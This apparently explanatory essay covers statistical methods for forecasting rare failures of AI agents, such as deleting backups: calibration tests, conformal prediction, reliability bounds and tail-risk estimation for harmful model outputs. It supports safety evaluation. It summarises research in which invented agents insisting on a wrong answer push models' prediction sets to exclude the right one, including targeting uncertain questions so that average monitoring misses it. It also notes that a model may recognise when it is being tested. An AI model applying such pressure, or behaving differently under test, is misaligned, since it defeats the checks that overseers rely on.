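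A score also doesn't show how much better anyone could have done. If the agent fails exactly when a disk is full, a forecaster who checks the disk can score 0. If its failures are pure chance, nobody can expect to beat 0.0099. Foster and Vohra make this point about log-loss, another scoring rule. A tester can't tell whether a score is good without already knowing how unpredictable the process is, so Foster and Vohra consider such rules good for comparing two forecasters but not for validating one.

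### Passing a calibration test by randomising

The forecaster who always says 1% at least knows the overall failure rate. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run without knowing even that. They treat forecasting as a game against Nature, their name for whatever produces the outcomes, and let Nature try to make the forecasts miscalibrated.

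If the forecaster can't randomise, Nature can make every forecast wrong by at least 50 percentage points by having the agent fail whenever the forecast probability of failure is below 50% and succeed otherwise. A forecaster can avoid this by choosing her forecast at random. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the usual assumption that Nature sees everything the forecaster does except the random draw. Nature may know that she will say 70% with probability one third and 50% otherwise, but it has to choose the outcome before it knows which she will say.

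The proof in Foster and Vohra's later survey fixes the number of tasks and allows only the forecasts 0, 1/k, 2/k, ..., 1. The forecaster's loss is her calibration score. The first step assumes that Nature must announce its strategy, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster can then work out the chance of failure on each task and round it to the nearest allowed forecast. Over a long enough run, her expected calibration score is at most 1/k.

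In the real game, Nature announces nothing. But the minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, shows that a player who may randomise is at no disadvantage when moving first. So the forecaster has a single randomised strategy that does just as well against every sequence of outcomes. Her record will look calibrated even though she learned nothing about the agent in advance.

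A tester might respond by checking for patterns. Suppose the outcomes repeat the sequence success, success, failure, failure, while the forecaster always says 50%. She is calibrated overall, and on the odd-numbered and even-numbered tasks separately, but a check on the tasks that follow two successes would expose her, because they are all failures. However, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that some forecasting scheme can pass an infinite list of such checks, including every check that a computer program can carry out. As Foster and Vohra explain, calibration ensures that forecasts will agree with past outcomes when we look back from some distant date. A customer needs forecasts that agree with the outcomes still to come, which calibration doesn't ensure.

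### Why other finite tests have the same weakness

Calibration is only one possible test. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result to a very wide class of tests, under these assumptions:

- The test gives its verdict after a fixed number of tasks, using only the forecasts and the outcomes.
- It passes a forecaster who gives the true probabilities with a chance of at least 1 − ε, whatever process produces the outcomes.
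- The forecaster knows the test and may randomise.

An ignorant forecaster can then pass with a probability of about 1 − ε on every possible sequence of outcomes. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) gives a short proof. A theory here is a complete set of probabilities for all future outcomes. F(ζ, μ) is the chance that the forecaster passes when she picks her theory at random from a distribution ζ and the outcomes follow the process μ.

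1. If the forecaster knew μ, she could use it as her theory, and F would be at least 1 − ε by the second assumption. So she has a good reply to every μ.
2. Any lottery over processes is itself a process, so Nature gains nothing by randomising.
3. F is linear in ζ and in μ, and because the test is finite, F changes continuously with μ. The set of processes is also compact, a technical condition that rules out certain gaps at its edges.
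4. Under these conditions Fan's minimax theorem lets us reverse the order of play. For any δ > 0, however small, one lottery ζ gives F(ζ, μ) > 1 − ε − δ for every μ.

Step 1 finds a different reply for each process, and step 4 turns these replies into one strategy that works against every process. Keeping the test secret doesn't help much, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a lottery over known tests, and the theorem covers such lotteries.

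The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because it shows that a cheating strategy exists without showing how to find it. Fortnow and Vohra designed a fast test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only if she could factor large numbers, which most experts believe no efficient program can do. Foster and Vohra conclude that we should be sceptical when a forecaster passes a test much simpler than itself. A neural network trained to predict an agent's failures will usually be far more complicated than the test it passes, so its record can't show whether it is cheating.

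### Exposing an ignorant forecaster

The theorem fails if we drop the assumption that the tester can use only the forecasts actually made. In *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009), the forecaster must hand over her whole theory before the first task, including what she would have predicted after outcomes that never occur.

Their test begins with a fixed list of infinite histories, s¹, s², s³, …, chosen so that every finite run of outcomes is the start of at least one of them. For each sⁱ, the tester defines a neighbourhood containing all histories that agree with sⁱ up to some task. She picks a task late enough that the forecaster's theory gives the neighbourhood, excluding sⁱ itself, a probability of at most 1/2^(k+i). These probabilities add up to at most 1/2^k over the whole list. She repeats this for every positive integer k, and rejects the theory if the actual history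 isn't on the list but, for every k, falls in at least one neighbourhood.

The chance of rejecting a true theory is below 1/2^k for every k, so it is zero. But for any lottery over theories, the forecaster is certain to fail on some histories. These histories form a large set in the topological sense, which depends on how they are spread among all histories, not on how probable they are.

Olszewski and Sandroni explain the value of such a test with a contract. Suppose a forecaster gains 1 for delivering a theory and loses 10 if the test rejects it, and that the test rejects a true theory at most 1% of the time. An informed forecaster expects to gain at least 0.9. If an ignorant one can cheat the test, she can secure about the same and will also sign. If she can't, her worst case is a loss of 9 and a very cautious person will refuse, so the contract can separate informed from ignorant forecasters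 before any outcomes arrive.

The test has considerable drawbacks. It requires predictions for every possible history, which someone who forecasts by judgment could hardly state, although a tester could run a software forecaster on invented histories. The basic test also needs an infinite record. A modified version can reject a theory in finite time, but Foster and Vohra note that a related test by Olszewski and Sandroni can take an extremely long time to expose an ignorant forecaster. Olszewski and Sandroni don't confidently recommend using the basic test or claim that an ignorant forecaster is likely to fail it. Given any finite list of processes, she can choose her lottery so that she will almost certainly pass if one of them is the real one.

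Another way out is to restrict the processes that Nature may follow. A process is exchangeable if reordering the outcomes doesn't change their probability, so that three failures in a hundred tasks are as likely to come at the start as at the end. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, such a process is like tossing a coin whose bias is fixed but unknown. Sandroni and Shmaya show that this restriction makes some tests safe from cheating, but only if the record is infinite. Shmaya had already proved that an infinite record isn't enough without a restriction. For tests that use only forecasts and outcomes, the results are:

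| | Finite record | Infinite record |
|---|---|---|
| Any process | An ignorant forecaster can pass | An ignorant forecaster can pass |
| Exchangeable processes only | An ignorant forecaster can pass | Some tests can expose her |

The lower left cell is surprising because a long enough finite record lets the tester estimate the coin's bias as accurately as she likes. But the forecaster doesn't have to commit to one bias. Her theory can assign probabilities to many possible biases and update those probabilities as outcomes arrive, as an honest forecaster's theory might.

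Finite tests are still useful under stricter assumptions. If the tasks are independent, the failure rate is constant, and the forecaster has to state that rate beforehand, a long record will probably refute a wrong figure. The minimax argument doesn't apply, because repeatedly tossing a coin chosen at random from two with different biases isn't equivalent to tossing one coin with a fixed bias. Trust in the forecast then depends on these assumptions as well as the record.

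The remaining option is to compare rival forecasters. *On comparison of expert* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) describes two methods for doing this. Al-Najjar and Weinstein use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecaster gave to the observed outcomes divided by the probability the other gave. If one of them knows the true process, then either the test identifies her or the other's forecasts are close to hers. Feinberg and Stewart use cross-calibration, which compares each forecaster's predictions with the outcomes separately for each combination of forecasts. For example, the tester could check how often the agent failed on tasks where one forecaster said 1% and the other said 20%. A forecaster who always says 1% would do badly on those tasks if the other's 20% forecasts were accurate.

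Methods that compare forecasters work well if at least one forecaster is informed. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, imagine that rain depends on a fair coin, while one forecaster always says 60% and another always says 10%. After ten wet days and ten dry ones, the likelihood ratio is (0.6 × 0.4)¹⁰ to (0.1 × 0.9)¹⁰, or about 18,000 to 1 in favour of the first. She is the better forecaster, but she is still wrong, because the true chance is 50%. Foster and Vohra also report Olszewski and Sandroni's result that, if no forecaster knows the truth, several can independently produce false forecasts that pass a comparative test. A company that picks the best of five risk models therefore knows which is best, but not whether any of them is good enough to protect its backups.

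### Split conformal prediction

All these tests are meant to show whether a forecaster knows something. Conformal prediction does not depend on the answer. It turns the outputs of any model, however poor, into prediction sets that contain the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

Suppose a model looks at each task before the agent starts and gives a probability to each of the labels "safe" and "unsafe". The split version of conformal prediction then works like this:

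1. Fix the model, and collect tasks with known outcomes that played no part in its training. Say there are 99 of these calibration tasks.
2. For each one, compute a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. A high score means that the model was surprised.
3. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the threshold.
4. For a new task, put every label whose score is at or below the threshold into the prediction set.

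The set contains the true label if the true label's score is no higher than the threshold. If the new task is exchangeable with the 99 earlier ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of ranking in the lowest 90, and ties can only raise that chance. In general, with n calibration tasks and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

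The argument requires exchangeability, but it doesn't require independent tasks or any assumption about the model's accuracy. Exchangeability fails if customers begin to send new kinds of task, if the developer updates the agent, or if people change what happens by acting on the forecasts. The 90% is also an average over all tasks and all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so it is not the chance that any particular set is right.

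### What can 95% coverage hide?

The share of sets that contain the true label is called their coverage. Imagine a system that gives the uninformative set {safe, unsafe} for 90% of tasks, where it can't be wrong. For the other 10% it names one label, and it is right half the time. Its coverage is

0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.95.

The developer could truthfully advertise 95% coverage even though only half of the system's informative forecasts would be correct. In a million tasks, the system would give 900,000 empty forecasts, which all count towards coverage, as well as 50,000 informative forecasts that are correct and 50,000 that are wrong.

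Set size shows part of the problem. The average set here contains 1.9 of the 2 possible labels, whereas a system that always named one label and was right 95% of the time would have the same coverage with an average size of 1. But a system can have high coverage and small sets and still miss every failure. If the agent fails on 1% of tasks, a system that always answers {safe} has 99% coverage with one label per set, the smallest useful size.

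This is why we also need conditional coverage, which is coverage within a particular group of tasks. The first system has 50% coverage among tasks for which it names a single label. The system that always answers {safe} has zero coverage among tasks on which the agent will fail, which are the tasks that matter most to a company worried about its backups.

Ordinary conformal prediction gives no guarantee for such groups. Barber and colleagues proved in 2021 that no method can guarantee exact conditional coverage for every possible input without assumptions about the data. A developer can still choose some groups beforehand and calibrate each one separately, if each contains enough examples. Collecting those examples may be the hardest part when failures are very rare.

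### When other agents insist on the wrong answer

A change in the model's surroundings can also invalidate a conformal guarantee. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated language models on multiple-choice questions they answered alone, then tested them after they had read answers from invented agents. In the main condition, these agents all gave the same wrong answer in a six-turn conversation.

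A made-up example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose calibration leads to a rule that keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.42. Without the conversation, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.55, so the set of kept answers includes it. After reading the conversation, the model gives the correct answer to the same question 0.25 and the wrong one 0.70, so the set contains only the wrong answer.

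In the main experiment, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from two standard test sets. Coverage fell from the promised 90% to 73.9% when the invented agents all gave the same wrong answer. It rose to about 94% when they were all correct or when they disagreed with one another.

Coverage fell further on some questions than on average. Hu and Su combined the four models into one predictor and looked at questions on which it was unsure but which its sets normally still covered. Coverage on these fell from 87.3% to 47.4%, while overall coverage was 75.7%. Without knowing the correct answers, an attacker could target the 10% of questions on which the predictor reported the least confidence and cut coverage on them from 92.2% to 51.9%. Overall coverage would fall only from 90.1% to 86.0%, which someone watching the average might not notice.

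This matters when a system acts on its prediction sets. Hu and Su tested a published safety rule under which the system acts alone if the set contains one answer and otherwise asks a person. On 12.1% of the questions where the pressure had changed the combined predictor's top answer from right to wrong, the set contained only the wrong answer, so the system would have acted on it. For the largest model they tested, Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 71.4%.

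The standard repairs didn't solve the problem. One reweights the calibration data to match a new mix of questions, but the mix hadn't changed. Another calibrates each model separately, but coverage still fell to between 61% and 74% for three of the four models. Calibrating on questions asked under the same pressure did restore 90% coverage, mainly by enlarging the answer sets from an average of 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. With those larger sets, the system acted alone on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% when it was calibrated and tested without pressure. Calibrating this way also requires the defender to foresee the attack.

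Another way of building the sets produced sets with an average of 4.0 of the four options. It seemed to resist the pressure because the sets ruled out almost nothing, so no attack could push the correct answer out.

Hu and Su don't claim the effect is universal. One model, Gemma-2-9B, kept its overall coverage at 90% with its own threshold, though not on the questions it was unsure about. All the models were fairly small, and nobody has yet carried out the whole attack in a working product. The result is still a warning for anyone who calibrates an agent that manages backups alone and then installs it among other agents, one of which might insist that an old backup is no longer needed.

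### Certifying the first part of an answer

Conformal methods can be useful when the certified claim is modest. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) applies them to the steps a language model writes on the way to an answer. The early steps are often right even when the answer is wrong. The paper's method, CROP, keeps the steps up to the first one that looks too risky and sends the rest for review or repair.

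A separate program gives each step a risk score, and CROP keeps steps until a score exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, it uses n worked solutions in which annotators have marked the errors. It takes the highest threshold for which

(1 + number of solutions whose kept steps include an error)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 solutions and a 5% target, the kept part may include an error in at most four solutions. The extra 1 counts the new solution as a failure too, so at most five of the 100 fail. Under exchangeability, the new solution is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its chance of failing is at most 5%. The proof relies on the fact that raising the threshold never removes a step, so an error that has entered the kept part stays there.

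At a 5% target, CROP kept 97.2% of the steps in a set of arithmetic problems and 81.6% in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A method that could only keep or discard whole solutions kept 95.8% and 77.9%. Cheung and colleagues also had four models finish the solutions from the kept steps. In five of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the final answers were more accurate than with the best alternative, but Llama 3.1 8B did worse on both sets.

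The certificate covers errors that the annotators marked, averaged over solutions. It doesn't cover errors they missed or show that the final answer is correct. The risk tended to be higher for harder problems and the longest solutions.

Cheung and colleagues left out a set of logic problems in which only 1.8% of the solutions contained a marked error. At a 5% target, CROP kept every step of every solution, yet the measured risk was only 1.7%. Similarly, if an agent fails on 1% of its tasks, a method with a 5% target could approve every task and meet that target without detecting a single failure.

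A stricter target needs more calibration tasks, because the formula can be satisfied only if 1/(n + 1) is at most α. With 10,000 tasks, the target can't be lower than one in 10,001.

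## How far do clean test results reach?

The number of tasks also limits what a developer can promise from a clean test record, and we can calculate that limit without a forecaster.

Suppose every task has the same probability p of ending in a deletion, and the tasks are independent. The chance that n tasks in a row are clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were one in 1,000, the agent would have had only a 0.005% chance of getting through 10,000 tests without a deletion, so we can reasonably dismiss that rate. If p were one in 10,000, it would have had a 37% chance, so we can't dismiss that one. The usual convention puts the limit at the rate that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

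(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 10,000 clean tasks, the 95% upper limit is about 3 in 10,000. An agent at that limit would delete backups on about 300 of the million tasks customers send. The true number may well be zero, but the developer can't promise fewer than 300 based on the test results alone.

The 95% describes the test method. An agent whose true rate is above 3 in 10,000 will pass a test of this length less than 5% of the time. The probability that this particular agent's rate is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible each rate was before the tests.

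A stronger claim needs many more tests. To support a failure rate of one in a million at 99% confidence, we need (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ = 0.01, which gives n ≈ 4.6 million. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives the same figure and argues that running that many tests is feasible for small programs. Ashmore's test system ran 320 cases a second on one processor core, so 4.6 million would take about four hours. A coding agent that needs ten minutes per task would take 88 years, or about a month if the developer ran 1,000 copies at once.

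Computing time may therefore be a smaller obstacle than the conditions Ashmore attaches to the figure. The test cases must occur in the same proportions as in real use, the test equipment must behave like the real equipment, and something must reliably decide whether each result is correct. A storage log can meet the last condition for deletions. It is much harder to collect 4.6 million tasks that resemble what customers will ask for.

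### Small risks over many tasks

If each task has a 0.9999 chance of being clean, the chance that 10,000 tasks are all clean is 0.9999^10,000, or 37%. The table extends the calculation and adds the number of clean tests needed to support each rate at 95% confidence.

| Chance that one task is clean | Chance that 10,000 are all clean | Chance that a million are all clean | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
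| 0.999 | 0.005% | Practically zero | 3,000 |
| 0.9999 | 37% | Practically zero | 30,000 |
| 0.999999 | 99% | 37% | 3 million |
| 0.99999999 | 99.99% | 99% | 300 million |

The bottom row applies to a developer who wants to offer customers a 99% chance of a million clean tasks. The test would have to be 300 times as long as the period of use it is meant to cover.

### A forecast from a uniform prior

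The upper limit concerns the deletion rate, but a customer would rather know the chance that the next million tasks will be clean. Bayesian statistics can answer that if we first choose a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the possible rates before any testing. A uniform prior treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Averaging over all of them, the chance that the first n tasks are clean is

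∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).

By the same formula, the chance that the first n + m tasks are clean is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m tasks are clean, given that the first n were:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After 10,000 clean tests, the estimated chance of no failures is 99.99% for the next task, 50% for the next 10,000 tasks and 1% for the next million. A salesperson could truthfully quote the 99.99% figure to a customer who needs the forecast for a million tasks.

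The prior may be far too pessimistic. Before testing, it gives even odds that the agent deletes backups on more than half its tasks, and nobody would release such a product. We can make the prior more favourable by replacing the 1 in the formula with a larger number k, so that the forecast becomes (n + k)/(n + m + k). This has roughly the effect of adding k imaginary clean tests to the real ones. For 10,000 clean tests to give a 99% chance of a million clean tasks, k has to be about 99 million. But with that k, the forecast was already 98.9999% before any testing, and the real tests raised it by 0.0001 of a percentage point.

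Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if a continuously running program has gone for some period without failing, and we began with no relevant beliefs, it has even odds of running for the same period again without failing. Anyone who wants much better odds over a much longer period has to get them from prior beliefs. In their example, an engineer who can test for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million failure-free hours essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing starts.

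### Can testing ever establish ultra-high reliability?

Littlewood and Strigini considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the usual standard for systems on civil aircraft. Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. But to have even odds that a system will run for a billion hours without a failure, testers would first have to watch it run without one for a billion hours, or 114,000 years.

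In the same year, Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that testing for a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight had an expected duration of over a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

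An AI developer can more easily run tests in parallel, because copying an agent costs far less than building another flight computer. At ten minutes each, the 300 million tests in the table would occupy 10,000 copies for about seven months. That would be extremely expensive, but far shorter than a million years. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. A system with one input a month would take only 16 days to test if each test took a tenth of a second. But the developer of the backup agent would still need 300 million realistic tasks, and might well replace the model before the tests were finished.

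Repairing each fault that testing reveals brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini show this with results from one military command system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Common faults show up early, so later faults take longer to find and repairing each one removes less risk. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only direct way to rule that out is another long clean run. This is a problem for language models, because retraining a model to fix one mistake can change its behaviour on tasks it used to handle safely.

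A company might instead have a second model approve each of the agent's commands. If each model misses one dangerous command in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same one only once in a million. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, the 1991 version of Butler and Finelli's paper, shows how much such a figure depends on independence. It considers three programs that vote on each output, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error. At one vote a second, the chance of a failure within an hour would be about one in 100 million if the errors were independent. Without independence, it could be anything up to about 1%. To establish independence by testing, engineers would have to measure how often the programs fail together, which is the rate that was too small to measure in the first place.

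Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. For example, two language models trained on similar text may both overlook that deleting a storage volume also deletes the backups on it.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as a good record for the company's development methods. If ten earlier products all met their targets, the uniform prior gives the next one an 11/12 chance of meeting its target, which leaves about an 8% chance that it won't. Combining this record with the test results helps, but they judged that it would not help enough.

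Their most practical suggestion is to design the software's surroundings so that nobody needs it to be ultra-reliable. British guidelines for nuclear power at the time never allowed anyone to claim a failure probability below one in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms. For the company with the backup agent, the equivalent would be to keep a second set of backups that the agent cannot reach.

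### What if the tests aren't independent?

Every calculation so far assumes that 10,000 tasks are 10,000 separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the developer wrote only 100 tasks and made 100 versions of each by changing file names. If the agent's success depends only on the underlying task, there are only 100 separate pieces of evidence, and the 95% limit rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 100.

The developer may not know how much the tests depend on one another. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes that doubt in the calculation. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, a method for assessors who can defend a few beliefs about a system but not a full prior. The assessor states those beliefs, and the method finds the prior consistent with them that gives the least support to the safety claim.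 The result is a lower bound on the confidence that the beliefs and the tests can justify.

An example from their follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), shows how this works. An assessor wants to claim that a failure rate is at most one in 10,000. Before testing, she is 75% confident that it is at most one in 100,000, a stricter target that the engineers were aiming for. If the tests are independent, the worst prior puts the 75% exactly at one in 100,000 and the other 25% just above one in 10,000. Those are the positions that make a clean record least likely from a good system and most likely from a bad one. After n clean tests, her confidence in the claim is at least

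0.75 × 0.99999ⁿ / (0.75 × 0.99999ⁿ + 0.25 × 0.9999ⁿ).

To allow for dependence between tests, Salako and Zhao use a model with one extra number, the probability that one failure is followed by another. If the tests are independent, this equals the ordinary failure rate. At the opposite extreme it equals 1, and every test has the same result as the first. A system with a failure rate just over one in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many there are.

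Now suppose the assessor gives a 5% chance to some positive dependence between tests. The worst prior takes that 5% from the bad systems and makes them the extreme kind. The bottom line of the formula becomes

0.75 × 0.99999ⁿ + 0.20 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.05 × 0.9999.

The last term doesn't shrink as n grows, which has a strange effect on the results:

| Clean tests | Minimum confidence if tests are independent | Minimum confidence with a 5% doubt |
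|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 90% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 85% |
| 500,000 | Over 99.9% | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

Once the assessor allows for doubt about the testing, a longer clean record eventually lowers their confidence, because even a good system, with a failure rate of one in 100,000, would be very unlikely to pass a million independent tests. A clean record that long is much easier to explain if something is wrong with the testing. Perhaps every test was too easy, the program that checks the results missed failures, or the model could recognise when it was being tested.

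The bottom right figure is a minimum level of confidence. It shows that the assessor's stated beliefs no longer support the claim, not that the agent is almost certainly unsafe. She could restore her confidence with independent evidence that the tests were varied and the checks worked. The figure also applies to the overall failure rate, not to the next task in the same series. In the extreme case, a series that starts cleanly stays clean, so the danger comes when a customer installs the agent somewhere new and starts a new series.

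Salako and Zhao found one belief that prevents the collapse. If the assessor assigns some probability to the system having no faults, a long clean record can't count against that possibility. If she assigns 75% to a faultless system and has the same 5% doubt, her minimum confidence rises towards 94% and stays there. They consider this belief reasonable for a very simple reactor protection system but not for the software that drives a car, and a language model seems closer to the driving software.

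### Using near misses to forecast rare failures

A pass-or-fail record also leaves out how likely each task was to fail. Language models usually choose their output partly at random, so the same task can end differently on different runs. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 test tasks each have a one-in-1,000 chance of ending in a deletion, and the rest have none. One run through the tests would have about a 90% chance of producing no deletions. But a million tasks of the same kind would include 10,000 risky ones and produce about ten deletions. The developer could find the risky test tasks before release by running each task many times.

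*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a forecasting method based on this idea. The paper defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The method measures this probability for a fairly small set of queries, then extrapolates from how it rises among the riskiest ones to estimate it for the riskiest query in a much larger set.

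The extrapolation relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Write Q(n) for the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Each probability p is first converted to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which increases with p. For a wide class of distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is close to a straight line once the score is high enough. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in their test set and extend it. This amounts to assuming that −log Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

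Suppose that in a test of 1,000 tasks, one task in 100 has a deletion probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁵. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 5, a factor of 5/6. Applying that factor again for each further tenfold step gives 4.17 for one task in 10,000, 3.47 for one in 100,000 and 2.89 for one in a million. The riskiest of a million tasks would therefore have a deletion probability of about 10^−2.89, or 0.13%, although no task in the test came close to that.

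The same example shows how sensitive the method is to its measurements. If the second measurement had been 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁵, the forecast for the riskiest task would have been 1.2%, about nine times as high. Fitting ten points gives more stable forecasts than fitting two, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts depend on which queries are in the test set.

To check the method, they took 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 queries for each, designed to extract instructions for making it. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries as the test set, forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecast with the measured value. They tested two Claude models, each before and after safety training. In most of these experiments, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful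 sentence rather than judging whole responses. This calculation takes a single pass through the model.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. Most of these large misses probably concerned tiny probabilities, because the average difference between forecast and measurement was under two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

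They also forecast the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one bad response when every query runs once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Among their measures, this is the closest to what a backup customer wants to know. When they used 1,000 test queries to forecast the risk over up to 500,000 later ones, the average error was a factor of 20 (1.3 powers of ten). They found that the aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was very risky.

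The method warns a developer of coming failures much better than a clean record does, but it is less useful as reassurance. If a forecast is too low by a factor of 20, a predicted 2% chance of losing a backup could really be around 40%. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by drawing both sets from the same pool. They point out that real attackers adapt their queries to the model and that customers find new uses for it, and they left both problems for later work.

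### Borrowing failures from an unsafe model

Measuring a probability of one in 10,000 by repetition takes tens of thousands of runs for each query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do it with less computation while still judging the model's whole response.

Testing one response per request can miss much of a model's harmful behaviour. Researchers put 313 harmful requests to five open models that had received safety training. When they took only the most likely response to each request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 random responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

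Their method is importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activity, and sample responses from that version instead. Harmful responses are then common, so each one has to count for less. If the original model gives response x a probability of p(x) and the unsafe version gives it q(x), the estimated risk from k samples is

(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. In the simplest case, suppose the unsafe version is harmful half the time and the original one time in 10,000, so that each harmful response has a weight of 1/5,000. Out of 500 samples about 250 will be harmful, and the estimate is 250 × (1/5,000)/500, or one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the researchers would most likely have seen no harmful response at all.

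The estimate is right on average only if the unsafe version can produce every harmful response the original can. It is also unreliable if the two models are very different, because a few responses may then have very large weights. Angell and colleagues address both problems by blending the two models and by having the original finish responses that the unsafe version began.

Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the comparison left out queries for which ordinary sampling found no harmful response, so it can't confirm the smallest estimates, which a developer with a million users would most want to check. Some of these are far below one in a million.

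The paper's most worrying result is that rewording a request can greatly raise the estimated chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in 7 million to one in 700 in the riskiest rewrite. A developer could therefore measure the risk of a test task very precisely and still learn little about the risk when a customer words the same task differently.

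To forecast the risk from unseen queries, they therefore used the whole spread of estimates. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. They estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 rewrites, and it predicted the worst risks in the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test, because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first. They also seem to have divided the rewrites at random, so most requests would have had versions in both groups, and new wordings of familiar requests are easier to forecast than new requests.

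Angell and colleagues also note that the method needs access to the model's weights and relies on another model to judge what is harmful, and that they tried it only on single exchanges with models that don't reason at length before answering. An agent that manages backups takes many steps, and the response to each command affects what it does next. The researchers outline how to extend the method to such cases but haven't yet tested the extension.

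### What would turn the extrapolation into a guarantee?

Both methods would give firmer forecasts if the developer knew how much later tasks could differ from the test tasks. Suppose no kind of task is more than ten times as common in use as it was in testing. The deletion rate in use can then be at most ten times the rate in testing, so the 95% limit rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. That limit is useful, but it still allows 3,000 deletions in a million tasks. Knowing that the tasks are independent, or that the line through the highest scores stays straight, would also make the probability more trustworthy but would not rule out a deletion.

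It would help much more to know that an agent that ever deletes backups must do so fairly often. Suppose any such agent deletes them on at least one task in 1,000. It would then have at most a 0.005% chance of passing 10,000 independent tests. If the odds were even to begin with, a clean record would make it over 99.99% likely that the agent never deletes backups, and at least as likely that it would delete none in the next million tasks. With the uniform prior, the same evidence gave only a 1% chance of a million tasks without a deletion. However, Jones, Angell and their colleagues found many queries with a small but real chance of a bad response, which is evidence against any such minimum rate for language models.

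If a program is simple enough, a developer can test every input and avoid extrapolating. Ashmore calculated that a 32-core computer could do this within a day for a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no settings, which makes about 134 million combinations. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, the result is a guarantee for as long as the program and the equipment stay the same. A coding agent accepts far too many possible inputs to test them all, and it may respond differently to the same input.

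Testing the server's access controls is more promising, because they don't depend on what the model does. The company can use the agent's token to attempt one deletion by each route that would destroy a backup. If the server rejects every attempt, those few tests can support a forecast for all million tasks, provided the list of routes is complete and the permissions stay the same.

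## What if the model reacts to the test or to the forecast?

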